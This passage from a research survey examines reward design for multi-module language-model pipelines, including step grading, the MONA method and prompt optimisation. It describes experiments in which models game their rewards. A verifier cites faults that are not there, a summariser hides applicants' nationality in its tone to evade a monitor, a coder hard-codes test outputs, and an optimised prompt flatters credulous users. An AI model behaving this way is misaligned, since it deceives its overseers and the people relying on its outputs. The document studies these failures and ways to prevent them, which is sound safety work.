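Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs a value for every combination of modules, so two modules need 4 values, six need 64 and 20 need about a million. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses counterfactual baselines that take less computation, often because they can reuse runs already sampled. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents with rewards derived from Shapley values. Credit for individual messages is rarer. In a collection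 of 84 works, Zhang found only one that explicitly uses counterfactuals to estimate it.

### Grading the steps

A developer can also grade each step by its own standard, for example by asking a judging model whether every sub-question leaves the answer for the solver to find. This adds information that the final score lacks, and a single-model experiment suggests that it can help. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that a model rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs behaved badly much more often, for instance by making things up. A reward that also covered how the model persuaded, together with explicit guidance and a better starting model, made it both better behaved and more persuasive.

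But a model can exploit a grade for a step as well. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and gives it a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. If $s$ is the experts' mark and $s'$ the verifier's, the reward for a correctly formatted reply was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because it omits a case. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but cites an algebra mistake that isn't there, earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues recognised this weakness, though they don't report how often the verifier cited nonexistent faults.

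They added a second check. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's reports, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from these grades to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the mark. The verifier's reward became

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

so a correct mark with an invented fault could now earn nothing. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these quality ratings, so some of the rise may come from reports that merely satisfy it. Experts also graded the finished system's proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That is strong evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the second check.

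Shao and colleagues used the same idea to train the proof writer to assess its own work. Without such training, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found errors. The new reward gave the proof's mark a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment 0.24. A worthless proof therefore gets 0.24 if the writer describes its errors accurately and 0 if the writer rates it as perfect.

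Even an accurate grade may be too weak to discourage planting answers if the module also receives the final score. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to clean sub-questions and 0.6 to sub-questions that contain an answer. Adding the expected final scores from the toy model, 0.2 and 0.7, gives 1.1 for the clean list and 1.3 for the planted one, so training still favours planting. A large enough weight on the grade would reverse this, but to choose it the developer would have to know how much the shortcut adds to the final score. The test-writing experiment had the same fault, because the program's reward also trained the test writing.

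### Removing the later reward

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to remove that influence. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns its own reward plus the expected rewards of everything that follows. MONA trains the policy $\pi$ to choose the action in situation $s_i$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i))$$

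where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without observing the outcome. In the decomposer example, the clean list earns 0.9 and the planted list 0.6, and the solver's success no longer affects the decomposer's reward.

The incentive theorem uses a causal diagram, in which an agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a causal path runs from the agent's action through that quantity to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has a control incentive over all current and later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has one over only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A test writer therefore has no incentive to make the next step easy, but it still has an incentive to make its tests look good to the overseer.

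MONA also worked in the loan experiment. A model could match the correct decision 70% of the time without using nationality, for an average reward of 0.4, and every time if it used nationality. Ordinary training exceeded 0.4, and MONA roughly reached it. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

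In one run, the sign of the monitor's penalty was accidentally reversed, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, probably because it was already disinclined to mention it. The penalty therefore seems to have contributed little, and MONA's advantage came mostly from removing the later reward.

A third experiment used a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box in the hole, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Farquhar and colleagues started one agent from a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA stopped the cheating, which shows that the method can remove an exploit the agent has already found.

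The evidence is less direct for separately trained modules, because one model performed both steps in both language-model experiments. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a game with two agents bidding in auctions, but ordinary training never settled on the collusion they expected, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. There seem to be no independent replications of the language-model experiments, and exact ones would be difficult because some of the training procedure is proprietary. The code for the grid game is public.

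### Approval that depends on the outcome

A developer might automate the approval by running the rest of the pipeline and using the result as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. A frozen model decided on each loan from the summary, and the reward for its decision became the approval for the summary. The summarising model again learned to convey nationality through its tone.

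The frozen model couldn't learn a code, but none was necessary because it was already more likely to reject an applicant described in negative terms. Approval now depended on the outcome, so a summary that leaked nationality scored higher. Freezing the downstream module prevents only exploits that require that module to adapt. Under ordinary training, the model first learned to write summaries in a way that also worked on a frozen decision-maker, and only later in a way that depended on its own second step.

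Optimas has the same weakness by design, because its local rewards are trained on the results of running the downstream modules. Using these rewards as approval in MONA would bring back the incentive to plant answers.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer approve a plan based on whether it seems good to them. Reward hacking can return if the overseer relies on someone else's prediction of the reward. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

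### Exploits that need one step, and the cost of caution

MONA doesn't prevent an exploit that a module can complete in a single step. In the coding experiment, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. A more common example is the reader in a retrieval pipeline, which comes last and so receives the final score as its immediate reward. If answering from memory is correct more often than answering from the passages, MONA doesn't change the reader's incentive to rely on memory. Getting the reader to use the passages would take a separate reward for doing so.

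An upstream module can also plant an answer when later rewards give it no incentive to do so. A judge might prefer a sub-question that names Pecos County to one that contains "#1" because the name sounds more precise. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA is not guaranteed to prevent such accidents, since the first step of an exploit can happen to look good by itself.

The drawback is that a module can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a blunder. Similarly, in the fact-checking pipeline, an overseer who liked complete questions would have discouraged the useful keyword queries.

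Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy, and so loses no performance, if the approval equals the true future value of each action under optimal play. But an overseer who could estimate that value would have little need for reinforcement learning to discover good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first, except where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and the monitor isn't fully reliable.

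### Optimising prompts instead of weights

Prompt optimisation still uses the shared final score but stores what is learned in the prompts. *GEPA* (2025) describes a pipeline optimiser in which a language model reads records of past runs, including reasoning, tool calls and error messages, and proposes revised prompts. The optimiser keeps those that score well.

Prompt optimisation can compete with training the weights. According to *KISS Sorcar* (2026), the prompt optimiser GEPA reportedly beat GRPO by up to 20 points, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the runs. These are the best cases from six tasks. The pipelines of Ziems and colleagues scored slightly lower on average with a different prompt optimiser than with reinforcement learning. Results also depend on the starting prompt. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for school mathematics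 problems, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%.

Prompt optimisation can also exploit a faulty score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a deployed system that had to identify defects and explain them. A revised prompt adopted the vocabulary that the judging model rewarded, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. In *PrefPO* (2026), a judging model checked the prompts themselves for signs of such exploits. It flagged 86% of the prompts from one optimiser, TextGrad, and 37% of those from PrefPO. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, one of them for a harmless request to answer in English, so some of the other flags are probably false alarms.

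The advantage is that a person can read the result. Biddulph and Carroll tested how much this helps in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026). They compared GEPA with reinforcement learning in three settings with deliberately faulty rewards:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it.
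- **Targeted flattery.** Simulated users described mistaken or speculative ideas. The reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically and correcting the sceptical ones.
- **Word chains.** The model linked words through common phrases, such as "rock" to "roll" to "dice", and then criticised its own chain. A judge read the criticism, so admitting a fault could lower the score.

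In all three settings, most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking also described it. Models that hacked at similar rates after reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. One prompt in the flattery setting sorted users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer" and told the model to "VALIDATE" the believer's suspicions. The models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned treating the two groups differently.

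Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions. The faulty reward generally fell, hacking became less common and performance on the intended task improved. Doing the same with trained weights would be much harder, because nobody can find the exploit in them and delete it.

The comparison somewhat favours prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model can hack without reasoning about it in writing, so the trained models had little need to mention it. Prompt optimisation was also weaker, since in two of the three settings no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA some examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap.

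Some exploits also survived the deletions. In the hinted questions, some hints looked like a grading script, and the phrase "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the script's answer more often. In the flattery setting, a list of jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. Neither instruction mentions an exploit. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found a more extreme case, in which text that people can't understand often has much the same effect as an ordinary prompt. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA write anything like that, and they expect it only if someone trains the optimiser to do so.

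Each of these experiments optimised the prompt of a single model. Biddulph and Carroll expect similar benefits for programs with several model calls, but they haven't tested this. In a pipeline, an exploit could go unnoticed in more places. A decomposer could learn to plant answers from a worked example with the names already filled in, without being told to do so. An optimiser could also weaken a role by deleting a sentence, such as the reader's instruction not to rely on outside knowledge, and the new prompt would contain nothing suspicious. Wahi reports a similar case in which an optimiser removed correct compliance rules because of faulty labels. Reviewers should therefore compare each new prompt with the old one.

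Prompt optimisation can also help a developer who intends to train the weights. In the experiments by Ziems and colleagues, it took far less computing time than training the weights, so a developer could run it first, look for exploits in the prompts and repair the scorer before training. This check would miss exploits that the model uses without instruction, as happened in an early version of the word-chain setting. The MuSiQue decomposer planted some answers even before reinforcement learning, so an optimised prompt might not contain an instruction to do so.
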